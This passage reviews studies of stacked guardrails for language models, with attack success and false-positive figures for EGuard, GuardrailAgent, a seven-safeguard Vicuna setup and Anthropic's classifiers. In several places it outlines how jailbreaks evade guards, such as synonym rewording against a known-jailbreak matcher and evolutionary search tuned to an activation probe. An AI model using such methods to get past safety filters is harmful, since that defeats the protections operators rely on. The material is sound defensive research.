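Huang and colleagues responded to DualBreach by building EGuard, which combines safe-or-unsafe labels from five text guards: Llama Guard 3, NeMo Guardrails, Guardrails AI, and the OpenAI and Google moderation services. A set of 100 decision trees, trained on 4,000 examples, turns the labels into one verdict.

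DualBreach reports that EGuard lowered evasion by 15.33% on average compared with Llama Guard 3. The results in its table don't match that figure. Across six kinds of prompt and three collections of requests, the average evasion rate fell from about 40% to 32%, which is 8 percentage points, or a fifth of the original rate. For DualBreach prompts, it fell from 95% to 88%.

Huang and colleagues tested EGuard only with prompts they had prepared with Llama Guard 3, so an attacker who adapted to EGuard might do better than 88%. They also don't report EGuard's false positive rate, so some of the improvement may come from blocking more requests overall, including harmless ones.

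The way EGuard combines the labels also matters. Google's service alone let through only 43% of the DualBreach prompts, so blocking every prompt that any guard flagged would have stopped more than half of them. EGuard's trees must often have passed prompts that Google's service flagged. They may have learned to discount its flags because too many are false alarms, in which case the stricter rule would also have blocked many harmless requests.

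GuardrailAgent provides some evidence for layering guards. Its first check compares a prompt with about 2,400 known jailbreaks, its second looks for attack methods described in 30 research papers, and its third compares the answer with about 900 known jailbreak responses. Chang and colleagues had a language model replace words in 1,440 attack prompts with synonyms until the prompts no longer resembled the known jailbreaks or 20 rounds had passed.

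| Prompts | Passed both input checks | Drew a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.9% | 4.9% |
| Reworded | 3.3% | 1.4% |

The rewording got 232 prompts past the comparison with known jailbreaks, but the second check caught all but 48 of them. Chang and colleagues suggest that the synonyms may also have removed features that made the jailbreaks work.

However, an attacker could try both the original and the reworded version of each prompt, and would then succeed at least 4.9% of the time. The rewording also targeted only one check and used no feedback from the others or from the target model. So although the experiment shows that evading one layer can make an attack less likely to pass the next, it doesn't test an attacker who tries to evade every layer.

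GuardrailAgent flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, so the two guards' detection rates aren't directly comparable. It was also slow. Its input checks took 6.8 seconds on average, and its output check took another 3.6.

### Seven layers, separately and together

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B and attacked them both one at a time and as a group. The seven were:

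- a guard with 8 billion parameters that read prompts and answers
- two activation probes, one in a middle layer of the target model and one in an early layer
- a filter for improbable text
- a test for unusual tokens
- an instruction that encouraged the target model to refuse
- a purifier that, like SmoothLLM, scrambled several copies of the prompt and took a vote

The probes, the filter and the token test were set to block 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions. An evolutionary search, adapted to each defense, then looked for fluent jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests in three separate runs. The last column of the table uses 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful ones.

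| Safeguards | Attack success rate | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| The guard alone | 3% | 26% |
| The other six together | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

Adding six layers to the guard lowered the attack success rate by about one percentage point, which could be chance, and more than tripled refusals of harmless requests. Without the guard, attacks succeeded 57% of the time against the six layers together, compared with 65% against the best single layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

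The layers interfered with each other on harmless requests. Run separately, the safeguards refused 60% of these requests between them, but the full system refused 83%, including 23 requests that no single safeguard had refused. The added instruction and the scrambling both change what the target model reads, so together they can cause refusals that neither would cause alone.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tried to predict the attack success rate against a combination by counting the requests on which every member failed when tested alone. For the six layers without the guard, this method predicted 47%, ten points below the actual rate. They warn that testing layers separately makes a pipeline look safer than it is.

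The warning is sensible, but random variation between searches may explain much of the gap. Two searches against the unprotected model succeeded on partly different requests, with a correlation of 0.62. With that correlation and the 74% success rate, the paper's formula gives an overlap of about 67%. The paper's method predicted the same overlap for the two probes, although neither probe blocked a single attack. The method would therefore have indicated some protection from two useless safeguards.

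The same problem makes shared weaknesses hard to measure. Two runs of the attack with no safeguard succeeded on overlapping sets of requests, and no pair of safeguards had noticeably more overlap in the requests they failed on. Much of the overlap arose because the target model readily answers some requests and resists others. Most of these safeguards barely affected the attack, so the results are little help in judging whether two strong guards would share mistakes.

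Layering guards looks more useful against a different kind of attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed also had a language model rewrite the prompts, using about a thirtieth as many attempts as in their other attack.

| Safeguard | Evolutionary search | Rewriting by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| The guard | 3% | 19% |
| Instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |

The guard nearly eliminated the evolutionary attack but hardly affected the rewritten prompts, and the instruction did the opposite. The filter for improbable text blocked every prompt with a fixed gibberish string and none of the fluent ones. A company facing many kinds of attacker might therefore want both the guard and the instruction, although the four pairs in the study didn't include that combination. The instruction alone also made the target model refuse 39% of the harmless requests.

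### Which differences between guards help

Few studies compare combinations of guards at a fixed false positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic set each combination's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. They averaged the guards' scores instead of letting each guard refuse on its own, so a single threshold controlled the false positive rate.

Combining two text classifiers of different sizes stopped somewhat more attacks than using either alone. Combining the larger one with an activation probe did much better. The probe's scores were less correlated with the larger classifier's scores than the smaller classifier's were. The advantage probably comes from reading activations instead of text, since all three had learned from the same kind of training data.

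*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) also found that probes and text guards have different strengths. A probe caught 60% of jailbreaks and Llama Guard caught 29%, at similar false positive rates (3.7% and 3.0%). Llama Guard did better on openly harmful requests, catching 97% against the probe's 65%. The two guards had different training data, which may explain part of the difference.

Neither comparison used attacks adapted to the probes. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the middle-layer probe caught 89% of plain harmful requests but none of the prompts that the search had adapted to it. Their attacker could check every candidate prompt against the probe's threshold, which is much harder on a commercial service.

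Anthropic's move from separate input and output classifiers to one transcript classifier suggests that giving a guard more context can help more than adding another guard. Both systems had the same refusal rate on WildChat. Testers needed an average of 27 hours to find each jailbreak that got the older system to answer every question, and they found only one such jailbreak on the newer system, after 100 hours. The newer system had only two serious failures in total, so chance could explain the difference.

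A different approach is to train a second model to predict when a guard is wrong. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested this on data unlike the training examples. With one method, following the second model's corrections would have raised accuracy by 15 percentage points for a guard from IBM's Granite family, but by only 7 for one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss. In general, the more accurate the guard already was, the less the second model helped.

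A business without access to the activations of the model it is protecting can't use the combination that did best in Anthropic's tests. It can choose text guards from different developers, but the DualBreach prompts got past several of those at once. Before paying for another guard, the business could test that guard on attacks its current one misses and count how many it catches at an acceptable false positive rate.
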